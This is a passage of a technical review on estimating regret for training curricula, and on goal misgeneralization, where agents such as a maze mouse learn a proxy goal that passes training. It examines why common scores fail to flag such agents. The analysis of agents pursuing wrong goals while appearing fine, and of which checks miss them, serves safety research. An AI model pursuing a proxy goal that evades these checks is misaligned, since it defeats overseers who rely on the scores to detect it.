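If the reward model is right, best minus average is on average a lower bound on regret, because the model could always give its best response. Best minus worst has no such guarantee. Here are the expected scores for problems with a right answer and six responses each:

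| Success rate | True regret | Best minus average | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Subtracting the worst response's score from the best gives the same result for a problem that the model nearly always solves and one that it nearly always fails. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that using the best response seen biases the estimate. They expect the bias to shrink as the model improves, but it shrinks only where the model starts to find the better responses.

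They trained Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and measured how often a judge preferred its responses to those of a reference model on 500 hard prompts. The win rate was 51.6% after ordinary offline training. A further round of training raised it to 60.1% with eva and 59.8% with new human prompts. Choosing the prompts for rewriting at random still gave 57.5%, so the regret score accounts for 2.6 points of eva's 8.5-point gain. Defining the score as best minus average instead of best minus worst made almost no difference, at 60.0%. Choosing the prompts with the smallest gaps gave only 52.3%.

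### Choosing problems by what the model learns

With two responses per problem, the expected value of best minus average is $p(1-p)$, which is learnability. Several later methods use learnability or something close to it. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) estimates it from repeated attempts and explains that problems with a value of 0 are useless for training, because common training algorithms compare each response with the average for the same problem. If all responses fail or all succeed, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps problems with intermediate success rates for the same reason. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) drops every problem that the model fails on all attempts and calls such problems intractable, though some of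 them may be solvable problems with a regret of 1.

Repeated attempts take a lot of computation, so some programs predict the success rate from the text of the problem instead. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out a flaw in choosing problems with a predicted rate near one half. A predictor that cannot distinguish problems the model always solves from problems the model never solves may predict 0.5 for all of them, although none would teach the model anything. Goldilocks therefore predicts how much the rewards for a problem will vary.

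Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR-CURATOR*, replace the regret score with an estimate of how much the latest training step improved the model. A second network, the curator, chooses the problems. After each step, the program estimates the gain on every chosen problem from the old responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\,A(y\mid x)\right],$$

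where $A$ is the response's reward minus the old model's average. This is importance sampling again, but between two very similar policies. Suppose the success rate rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Correct responses become 1.5 times as likely and have an advantage of 0.8, while wrong ones become 0.875 times as likely and have an advantage of −0.2. The result is 0.2 × 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.10, which is the gain. The curator then favors problems similar to those with large gains.

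Gu and colleagues compared this with random selection, SEC and PCL. SEC sorts problems into categories and favors those with large advantages of either sign. PCL picks problems with a predicted success rate near one half. The table shows the percentage of test problems that a 3-billion-parameter model solved.

| Test | Random | SEC | PCL | Actor-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 44.7 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
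| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 35.1 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| ARC-1D (pattern puzzles) | 26.7 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| MATH500 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

Actor-Curator scored highest on four of the five tests, but its lead on AIME was just two problems out of 30. Random selection scored highest on MATH500. Each figure is the highest of about ten measurements taken during training, which inflates every method's score.

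None of this estimates how far the model falls short. In the worked example, the gain is 0.10 while the remaining regret is 0.70. If every recorded response to a problem fails, all advantages are 0 and so is the estimated gain. Gu and colleagues prove a bound on "regret", but it concerns how well the curator chooses problems.

### Two successes in twenty tries

Testers also commonly compare a model's best response with its average one. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 of 20 tries, so its mean score is 0.10. Its chance of at least one success in 10 tries can be estimated as the chance that 10 of the 20 recorded tries, chosen at random, include a success. They include none only if both successes are among the 10 left out, which has a probability of 10/20 × 9/19, or about 0.24. The estimate is therefore 0.76, and the gap between the best of 10 and the mean is 0.66.

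The simpler calculation, 1 − 0.9¹⁰, gives 0.65, but its estimates are too low on average because underestimating the success rate lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. The counting method is unbiased but still imprecise, since two successes in 20 tries are compatible with success rates from about 1% to 32%. The chance of at least one success in 10 tries could therefore be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.98.

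The gap measures how much a user would gain over the mean score by using a perfect checker, which picks a correct response out of ten whenever there is one. A large gap may reflect luck more than skill. For example, a model that guesses at random among four options has a mean score of 0.25 but a 94% chance of at least one correct answer in ten.

The gap does not capture the shortfall on problems the model never solves. If the model fails all 20 tries at a problem, the estimate is 0 for any number of tries up to 20. A model with a true success rate of 1% fails all 20 tries 82% of the time, but more tries would eventually correct the estimate. If the true success rate is 0, more tries cannot show whether the problem is solvable, as with the stocked and the empty maze.

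*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 research proposals from language-model agents with the work that human researchers in the same areas went on to pursue. The agents fell well short of the human level, and performance leveled off well below it even with groups of agents up to 17 times larger. The comparison uses the researchers' choices as the standard, so a better idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss.

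### Experts as comparators

A human solution can reveal a shortfall on a task that the model never solves. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them by comparing them with human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data. The model under test proposes experiments, and a separate model, the same for everyone, writes the code and runs them. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same limits. They compared each model with the best human attempt at each task.

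On a scale where a weak starting solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, GPT-5.2 from December 2025 averaged 0.70, so it fell short by about 0.30 or more. Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, averaged 1.14, with a 95% interval from 1.01 to 1.31, and was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time. The comparison if anything favors the experts, because the human score is the best of about three attempts per task, while the model's is an average over six.

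The estimated shortfall of Opus 5.5 is now −0.14. Replacing this with 0 gives a valid lower bound on its regret, but the true regret could still be large. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks where the best achievable score is far beyond expert performance, so a model that matches the experts may still fall far short of the best score.

Their measure of efficiency has a similar limit. Once a model beats the experts' best score, a direct comparison shows only how quickly it reached that score. They therefore compare the newest models with an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and convert the result. Opus 5.0 is about 1.3 times as efficient as the experts, so a model twice as efficient as Opus 5.0 would count as about 2.6 times as efficient as the experts. They can then rank models that have passed the experts, but they still don't know how far those models are from the best possible result.

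Models can also look worse because the experts had more information. In a variant of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the validation data from the models, and Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had both, so the lower figure reflects both weak research and missing information. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant.

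They also compared each model's final submission with the best one it had produced in the same run. The gap was smallest for the weakest and the strongest models, so it is a poor guide to an agent's overall shortfall.

### When the answer key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with experts' written solutions to 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve most of them in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search, solved 49. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but when the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions and confirmed that Astra's answers were correct.

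Such errors matter more for better models. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong and the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the model truly fails 30% of the problems, about 10% of its apparent failures are correct answers marked wrong. If it truly fails 2%, about 71% are, so most of the measured shortfall in this example comes from errors in the key. Checking every apparent failure corrects this, but it does not find problems where the model and the key share an error. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who re-graded leading physics benchmarks also found broken evaluations.

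Human solutions are still useful for the one problem that Astra failed, which asks for an equation that produces a given curve. None of the five agents solved it, and Astra solved every problem that any of the others did. Comparing Astra only with the other four agents would therefore have put its shortfall at zero, as PAIRED does when both of its agents fail. Only the human solution shows that the problem can be solved. But part of this shortfall may be irreducible, because the person who set the problem started from the equation and the solution relies on a play on terms in the prompt.

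### Shortfall according to a reward model

Most requests to a language model have no answer key. In eva, Ye and colleagues use a reward model instead and assume that its scores are correct. They therefore estimate the shortfall relative to the reward model, and any errors in its scores carry over into the estimate.

A reward model's errors cancel out only if they add the same amount to every response to a prompt. Otherwise, even if all the responses are equally good, the one that the model overrates most will appear to beat the average, just as the highest of many noisy policy estimates does. Scoring the same responses again would not help, because a reward model normally repeats its errors.

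A program that favors prompts with large gaps will also tend to favor those where the reward model is wrong. Ye and colleagues warn that the rewritten prompts may differ from anything in the reward model's training data, which makes errors more likely. Reward model errors can also hide a shortfall. If the reward model overrates long, confident responses and the language model has learned to write only those, all the scores are high and the gap is small, even if the responses are poor.

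A reward model can rank every response correctly and still give the wrong gap between the best response and the average. The usual test of a reward model, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, ignores how far apart the scores are, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out. One reward model might score three responses 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, while another scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The ranking is the same, but the best score exceeds the average by 0.01 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. The paper proves that scores too close together slow training, however accurate the ranking. In its experiments, an imperfect reward model with more widely spread scores sometimes trained a model better than the true reward did, so success in training is weak evidence that the gaps are right.

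A safer estimate uses the reward model only to pick the best response to each prompt. People then grade that response and a randomly chosen one without knowing which is which, and the average difference between the two grades is the estimated gap. If all the responses are equally good, this estimate will be close to 0.

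## Do the estimates flag an agent that pursues the wrong goal

Every estimate so far measures how much reward an agent misses, whatever the cause. The agent may lack the skill to do better, or it may use its skill to pursue the wrong goal, as in goal misgeneralization. The true regret reveals an agent that pursues the wrong goal, because it is high wherever that goal conflicts with the intended one. But the scores that training programs compute from the agent's own experience are mostly 0 for such an agent.

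### Proxy goals and distinguishing levels

The people who train the mouse want it to reach the cheese. The reward function they intend, which gives 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for everything else, is the *true goal*. If the cheese is in the top-left corner of nearly every training maze, a reward function that gives 1 for reaching that corner rewards nearly the same behavior. This second function is a *proxy goal*. Nobody trains the mouse on it, and perhaps nobody has thought of it.

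Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so practice in this level never discourages a mouse from running to the corner. In a *distinguishing level*, some policy that is best for the proxy goal is not best for the true one. With $R$ for the true goal and $\tilde R$ for the proxy goal, a level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy $\pi$ satisfies both

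$$\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}V^{\tilde R}(\pi';\theta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad G^{R}(\pi;\theta)>C.$$

For example, if the cheese is in the bottom-right corner, a mouse can run to the top left, wait there until time runs out, and finish with a true return of 0.

The definition requires only that *some* such policy exist. Another mouse might satisfy the proxy goal perfectly by touching the top-left corner and then collect the cheese, which the proxy goal neither rewards nor forbids. If walls seal off the corner, every policy is equally good for the proxy goal, including one that avoids the cheese, so the level still counts as distinguishing. A level where walls seal off the cheese is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese lies, because every policy is equally good for the true goal. A program that looks for distinguishing levels therefore has to tell solvable mazes from impossible ones, the same difficulty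 as with the stocked and the empty maze.

### How a wrong goal survives training

Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are $C$-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the share of $C$-distinguishing levels is $\beta$. All returns lie between 0 and 1. Training seldom finds the best policy, so assume it finds one with an average return within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training may find a policy that is perfect for the proxy goal in deployment but loses more than $\beta C$ on the true goal.

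The proof constructs this policy. It does whatever is best for the proxy goal in non-distinguishing levels, where this loses nothing. In distinguishing levels, it follows a policy that is best for the proxy goal but loses more than $C$. Its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, because it can lose at most 1 in any level. Its average loss in deployment is more than $\beta C$.

If $\alpha=0.01$, $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.9$, the policy loses at most 0.01 per episode in training and more than 0.81 per episode in deployment. Watching it in training is unlikely to help much. The probability that 100 random training episodes include no distinguishing level is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

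The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy, not that it will. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what affects which goal an agent learns. They trained 108 agents to walk to an object of a given shape and color, then offered each agent pairs of other objects. Shape tended to affect the agents' choices more than color did, and preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different target. Two agents can therefore do equally well on their latest training task and still pursue different goals elsewhere.

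Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw a similar effect when the proxy goal was a dish that usually held the cheese. They varied how many copies of the dish's position the mouse's input contained. Even agents trained on random levels mostly went for the cheese when there was one copy, but they became much more likely to go for the dish when there were more.

### Why minimizing the worst regret would prevent it

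Suppose a designer always picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and training brings the agent's worst regret to within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the agent's average return is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best on *every* distribution over levels.

An agent that sees the whole level can in principle act optimally in each one, so the lowest possible worst regret is 0, and the trained agent's worst regret is at most $\varepsilon$. An average over levels cannot exceed the worst of them, so the average regret in deployment is also at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the mouse loses at most 0.01 per episode in deployment, compared with more than 0.81 for the policy above. This bound holds however rare distinguishing levels were among the original training levels. Nobody has to know the proxy goal in advance, because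 if the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is highest where the cheese is away from the corner, and the designer moves the cheese to such places.

They also prove the converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every distribution has a worst regret within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible. This would hold even if training on another objective happened to produce the policy.

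Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a designer that looks for mazes with low returns instead of high regret. In most runs of the cheese-in-the-corner task, impossible mazes made up about 80% of its store, although only about 18% of the mazes with the cheese in the corner were impossible to begin with. The agents did badly even in mazes with the cheese in its usual place.

The guarantee still depends on strong assumptions. The designer must be able to build distinguishing levels, and the situations in deployment must belong to the level space. The reward function must also be right in those rare levels. If the people who wrote it never considered a situation, an agent can have no regret there and still do the wrong thing.

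The bound also assumes that the agent sees the whole level. If it doesn't, the bound grows by the irreducible regret in the levels the designer settles on minus that in deployment. The T-mazes of Beukman and colleagues, where the agent has to guess a direction, have an irreducible regret of 1. If the agent is deployed in ordinary mazes that it could solve perfectly, the bound grows by 1, which is more than the highest return available in those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a refinement like Beukman and colleagues' could deal with this.

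Even if we knew the correct regret, we could not tell from it whether the agent does harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that theory based on the best possible performance cannot separate disappointing behavior from destructive behavior. They compare the agent's value with the *baseline value*, which is the value obtained if nobody deploys the agent. Suppose the best obtainable value is 1 and the agent's value is 0.7, so its regret is 0.3. Deploying the agent is an improvement if the baseline is 0.6, but makes things worse if the baseline is 0.9.

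To measure how bad such a loss is, they add an *orthogonal value*, the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. If that value is 0.1 and the baseline is 0.9, the agent has undone a quarter of the difference between them. In the mouse's mazes, nobody gets any cheese without the mouse, so the baseline is 0, and a mouse that runs to the wrong corner fails to help but does no harm.

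### What an error in the estimate does to the guarantee

The guarantee assumes a designer that knows the true regret. Suppose instead that it has an estimate for every level, that each estimate is within $b$ of the truth, and that it picks the level with the highest estimate. Write $\theta^*$ for the level with the highest true regret and $\hat\theta$ for the level that the designer picks. Then

$$G(\hat\theta)\;\ge\;\hat G(\hat\theta)-b\;\ge\;\hat G(\theta^*)-b\;\ge\;G(\theta^*)-2b.$$

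The middle step holds because the designer picked the level with the highest estimate, and the other two hold because no estimate is off by more than $b$. The chosen level's regret is therefore at most $2b$ below the highest regret. The gap can reach $2b$. If $b=0.1$, levels with regrets of 0.5 and 0.3 can both have an estimate of 0.4, and the designer may pick the one with a regret of 0.3.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the designer's choice is always within $\eta$ of the worst regret, the agent's average return is within $\varepsilon+\eta$ of the best on every distribution. Setting $\eta=2b$ gives a bound of $\varepsilon+2b$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, this means:

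| Largest error in any estimate | Most the agent can lose per episode |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 2.01 |

When returns lie between 0 and 1, the last two rows give no guarantee. An estimator that gives 0 for a distinguishing level where the mouse's regret is 1 belongs in the last row. A better formula based on the same information would not help. For the same reason as with the stocked and the empty maze, any estimate based only on the mouse's moves and rewards is off by at least 0.5 in some level, so $b$ is too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

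Some errors do less damage than this bound allows. The regret of the chosen level falls below the worst regret by at most

$$\big[\hat G(\hat\theta)-G(\hat\theta)\big]-\big[\hat G(\theta^*)-G(\theta^*)\big],$$

the error in the chosen level minus the error in the worst one. If every estimate is 0.3 too high, the errors cancel and the designer picks correctly. If estimates can only be too low, as with most comparators, the loss is at most the amount by which the designer underestimates the worst level, so the bound grows by $b$ instead of $2b$. This is still no help when the estimate for that level is 0 and the truth is 1.

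The guarantee also requires accurate estimates only for the agent's final policy, but that is the hardest case. Early in training, the mouse moves almost at random and sometimes bumps into the cheese wherever it is. Once the mouse has settled on running to the corner, its episodes no longer contain any sign that it could do better.

Training can still succeed when the guarantee is empty, because the bound covers the worst combination of errors. We have to compute the scores to see which levels a designer would actually choose.

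### The mouse that always goes to the corner

Suppose the mouse has learned to run to the top-left corner and wait there. In a new maze, the cheese is 20 steps away in another direction and nothing blocks the path. The mouse's return is 0 in every episode. Without discounting, the best possible return is 1, so the regret is 1, the highest it can be. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, the best return and the regret are both about 0.98.

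Their experiments use two estimates, which differ only in where the best return comes from:

$$\hat G_{\text{max-latest}}=\hat V_{\max}(\theta)-\hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta),\qquad \hat G_{\text{oracle-latest}}=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-\hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $\hat V_{\max}$ is the highest return any version of the agent has achieved on the level, and $\hat V_{\text{latest}}$ is the current policy's average return. Max-latest resembles MaxMC but uses measured returns instead of the critic's predictions. Oracle-latest uses a solver's return as the best return.

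The other scores depend on the critic's predictions. An accurate critic predicts 0 throughout. But a critic trained on the same mazes as the mouse may have learned the same mistake. Nearly every walk to the corner in those mazes ended with cheese, so the critic may predict 0.9 for any mouse heading there. The table uses undiscounted full-episode returns and assumes that this faulty prediction stays at 0.9 until time runs out.

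| Estimate | Accurate critic | Critic that expects 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value loss | 0 | 0.9 |
| PVL | 0 | 0 |
| MaxMC | 0 | −0.9 |
| MNA | 0 | 0 |
| Max-latest | 0 | 0 |
| Oracle-latest | 1 | 1 |

When the critic is accurate, only the solver shows that this mouse is pursuing the wrong goal. Every other estimate is the same for this mouse as for one that has mastered its maze.

With the faulty critic, every advantage is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. PVL discards negative advantages, so it stays at 0. MaxMC subtracts 0.9 from a best return of 0, which ranks the level with the highest regret below levels the mouse has mastered. MNA would score the fall from 0.9 to 0 as 0.9, but Mead and colleagues set the score to 0 for any level the agent has never solved.

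Of the four scores, only the absolute value loss flags the agent, and it does so unreliably. With the settings of Abdel Sadek and colleagues ($\lambda=0.95$ and a limit of 128 steps), the critic's error at the end of the episode counts for little in the early steps, and the average falls from 0.9 to about 0.15. The signal also disappears once the critic has learned to predict 0 in this maze, and it would be just as large if a wall sealed off the cheese.

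Still, a large disappointment in a new level is worth checking. It means the critic predicted that the mouse would succeed there, which is a common sign that the level resembles training in a misleading way. A person could check by hand, or with a solver, whether the mouse could have reached the cheese in each such level.

### If the mouse sometimes stumbles on the cheese

Real policies are usually somewhat random. Suppose the mouse occasionally strays from its route and finds the cheese in 2% of episodes. Its regret is 0.98, and an accurate critic predicts a return of 0.02 at the start of each episode. MaxMC, measured at that point, is 0 until the mouse first finds the cheese and 0.98 from then on.

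| Episodes on this level | Chance of at least one success | Average MaxMC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 150 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

After 50 episodes, the MaxMC score is exactly right in about 64% of such mazes and 0 in the rest. PVL averages about 0.02 regardless of the number of episodes. If the critic still predicts a return of 0.9, a success raises the MaxMC score only to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

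But whether a new level enters the store usually depends on the mouse's first turn on it. In the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, each turn lasts 128 steps, which is also the limit for one episode, so a mouse that waits in the corner completes only one episode. The max-latest estimate is then 0 whatever the mouse did, because the highest return and the average return are the same after one episode.

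Trying many mazes makes up for some of this. Suppose the program tries 100,000 new mazes, of which 1,000 (1%) are distinguishing. The mouse finds the cheese on its first attempt in about 20 of the 1,000. With an accurate critic, MaxMC gives these 20 a score of 0.98, which places them at or near the top of the store, so the mouse practices on them. The program misses the other 98% of the distinguishing mazes, but a few may be enough to teach the mouse about cheese.

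A safety check needs the score to be right in the particular maze being checked. If someone wants to know whether the mouse will fail there, it does not help that the score would have been right in 20 other mazes.

### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how well regret-based training works in practice. Their three environments are 13-by-13 grids with random walls, and the agent sees the whole grid.

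| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese in a random place |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

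The labels are approximate because some mazes in the last column are impossible. In the main experiments, the input encodes the dish six times, which makes it easier to notice than the cheese. The solver finds the shortest path for the two cheese tasks and compares 21,600 possible collection orders for keys and chests.

They trained agents with three methods: random levels, the version of PLR that learns only from replays, and ACCEL, which also edits stored levels. PLR and ACCEL each ran once with max-latest and once with oracle-latest. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the generator's levels, with 0% and 100% for comparison. After training, each agent played 256 distinguishing levels. Agents that did badly on these levels pursued the proxy goal in them, but still did well on the usual levels.

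| Training method | When the agents learned the true goal |
|---|---|
| Random levels | From a share of about 1% with the dish, and about 10% in the other two environments |
| PLR and ACCEL, with either estimate | At 1% with the cheese in the corner, and in some cases at lower shares |
| ACCEL with oracle-latest | At every share above zero, in all three environments |
| ACCEL with max-latest | Less often than with random levels in keys and chests |

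The result for ACCEL with the solver is remarkable because it had so few distinguishing levels to work with. At a share of 0.001%, the settings imply that the generator produced only about 16 of them, out of some 1.6 million levels, during a whole run with cheese. ACCEL could not turn a usual level into a distinguishing one, because its edits never moved the cheese away from the corner or the dish. It had to identify the few that the generator produced and fill its store with variations of them. PLR with max-latest was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall.

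The stored levels fit this explanation. Except with max-latest in keys and chests, PLR and ACCEL trained the agents on a larger share of distinguishing levels than the generator supplied. This share fell as distinguishing levels became rarer, and where it fell too far, the agents learned the proxy goal.

Training longer on random levels was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. With the dish and a share of 0.1%, agents trained on random levels gradually learned to go for the cheese after training past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, they still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than agents trained with most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

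The choice of edits also mattered. In a separate test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese anywhere. With either estimate, its store then filled with distinguishing levels even if the generator never produced one. A worse estimate may therefore be enough when the designer can easily build the right levels.

Max-latest is 0 for a mouse that always goes to the corner, but it still worked in training, probably because the program starts scoring levels while the mouse moves at random. At that stage the mouse finds the cheese in many different places and leaves a record of high returns. It then practices on these levels before it has a firm habit of running to the corner. However, max-latest is not a good test of a finished agent, because the estimate is 0 when a mouse that already has the habit is given a maze that no earlier version has played.

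Some failures were also hidden in the averages. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents from one training run of each method in 122 copies of a maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Agents generally succeeded in more positions when they were trained with more advanced methods or larger shares of distinguishing levels. But some had blind spots, positions where they failed to collect the cheese even though they could collect it elsewhere in the same maze. A test on random mazes would show these blind spots only as a slightly lower average.

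### Keys, chests and a misleading estimate

In keys and chests, ACCEL with max-latest did worse than training on random levels. Opening a chest earns 1 point and uses up a key. Every level has either three keys or three chests, so an agent can open at most three chests. Keys are scarce in the usual levels, so it makes sense to collect every key. In a distinguishing level, an agent with that habit wastes time collecting keys it will never need.

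Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute the failure to the best return seen. With ten chests around, even a clumsy agent will sometimes open three. With only three chests in the maze, it rarely opens all of them by chance. Here is a made-up example:

| | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |
|---|---|---|
| Best obtainable return | 3 | 3 |
| Best return seen | 3 | 1 |
| Agent's average return | 2.5 | 1 |
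| True regret | 0.5 | 2 |
| Max-latest | 0.5 | 0 |

The designer should pick the level with ten keys, where the regret is four times as high, but it picks the other one when it uses max-latest. ACCEL then makes edited copies of that level with the same number of keys and chests, so more of the stored levels are the wrong kind. PLR makes no copies and erred less. An agent trained on random levels still encounters distinguishing levels as often as the generator produces them.

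Letting ACCEL's edits sometimes change the number of keys and chests, in the same proportions as the generator, did not help. The failure came from the estimate. When the solver's return replaced the best return seen (oracle-latest), ACCEL taught agents the true goal in this environment even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

Most environments have no solver. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest estimating the best return with a separate agent, as in PAIRED, or from a critic's predictions. But a critic or separate agent that learns from the same levels may also come to overvalue keys.

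## Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

We can't tell why an agent falls short from its regret alone, even if we know the regret exactly. For example, suppose two mice are in a maze where the cheese is far from the top-left corner. One mouse runs straight to the corner and waits there. The other has learned almost nothing and wanders around its starting point until time runs out. Both get a return of 0 where 1 was possible, so both have a regret of 1.

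The two mice need different remedies. Practice in the usual mazes would help the lost mouse but only make the other one faster at reaching the corner. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a wrong goal as the more dangerous failure, because a capable agent can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

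### Regret under a second goal

Regret depends on a reward function, and nothing stops us from computing it for one that we do not want the agent to pursue. The result for a candidate proxy goal is the agent's proxy regret. If the proxy goal gives 1 for reaching the corner, the mouse in the corner has a proxy regret of 0 and the lost mouse has a proxy regret of 1. Together, the two regrets allow four combinations:

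| Regret under the true goal | Regret under the proxy goal | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The agent pursues the true goal |
| High | Low | The agent pursues the proxy goal |
| High | High | The agent lacks skill, or pursues some other goal |
| Low | Low | The agent satisfies both goals, or the level cannot tell them apart |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the same reasoning to diagnose goal misgeneralization in their mice, which got high proxy returns in the distinguishing levels.

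A low proxy regret can mislead. If walls seal off the corner, every policy has a proxy regret of 0, and the lost mouse seems to pursue the corner. The proxy goal may also be easy to reach by accident. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used mazes of 5 by 5 squares with a limit of 500 steps, and even an agent that moved at random usually reached a goal object in time. Measuring a random agent in the same levels therefore provides a useful baseline. If its proxy regret is 0.9 and the trained agent's is 0, the trained agent is clearly heading for the corner. If the random agent's is 0.1, the comparison is only weak evidence that the trained agent is doing so.

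The proxy regret also needs a reliable figure for the best possible return. Suppose we use the best return the mouse has achieved so far, and the lost mouse has never reached the corner or the cheese. Both regret estimates are then 0, and the mouse seems fine. If a solver supplies the true regret but we still estimate the proxy regret from the mouse's record, the true regret is high and the proxy regret is low, which wrongly suggests that the mouse has the wrong goal.

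### The original demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization experimentally in deep reinforcement learning, using modified video games. In CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to that end.

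They counted the two kinds of failure separately. An agent that died or got stuck had failed for lack of skill, while one that missed the coin and reached the end had pursued the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the second kind of failure much rarer. They also worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end collected it somewhat more often than that, so they did not ignore it completely. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and those agents went on to collect coins placed anywhere.

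In another test, which involved no special location, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way.

Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's predictions across 950 images from CoinRun were much higher near the end of the level, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the critic's prediction was highest just before it. The agent had learned to go right while the critic had learned to value the wall, so a score that compares an agent with its critic can measure a disagreement between two wrong goals.

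### When nobody has a candidate goal

To use the table of four combinations, someone must first think of the corner as a possible goal. Without a candidate, we would have to infer the goal from behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behavior alone cannot determine the goal, because any behavior is compatible with any goal under some assumption about how the agent plans. A mouse that always runs to the corner may want to be there and plan well. It may want the cheese but have a planner that leads to the corner whatever the goal is. Or it may want to avoid the corner but always choose the worst action for doing so.

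Watching the mouse in more mazes would not help, because all three explanations predict the same moves everywhere. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either, because the absurd ones are only a few lines longer than a description of the behavior itself. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about human preferences, but the argument applies to any policy. Choosing between the explanations requires an assumption that we cannot get from observation. For the mouse, we could reasonably assume that the skill it shows in the usual mazes carries over to new ones.

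Langosco and colleagues made such an assumption precise in a small grid world. They compared how likely a path would be if the agent were heading for one of the accessible squares with how likely it would be if the agent followed an arbitrary rule. For an agent that went to the goal's old position, the path was about 8 million times as likely under the first hypothesis, so the probability that it was pursuing a goal was above 0.999. For an agent that had memorized one route and got stuck elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. They add that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and that it is hard to say in advance which goals are plausible.

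MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They ask how well the hypothesis that an agent pursues a certain goal predicts its actions. For each level of success at the goal, they take the most random policy that achieves it. They then pick the one that best predicts the agent and compare it with guessing at random among the $|A|$ available actions:

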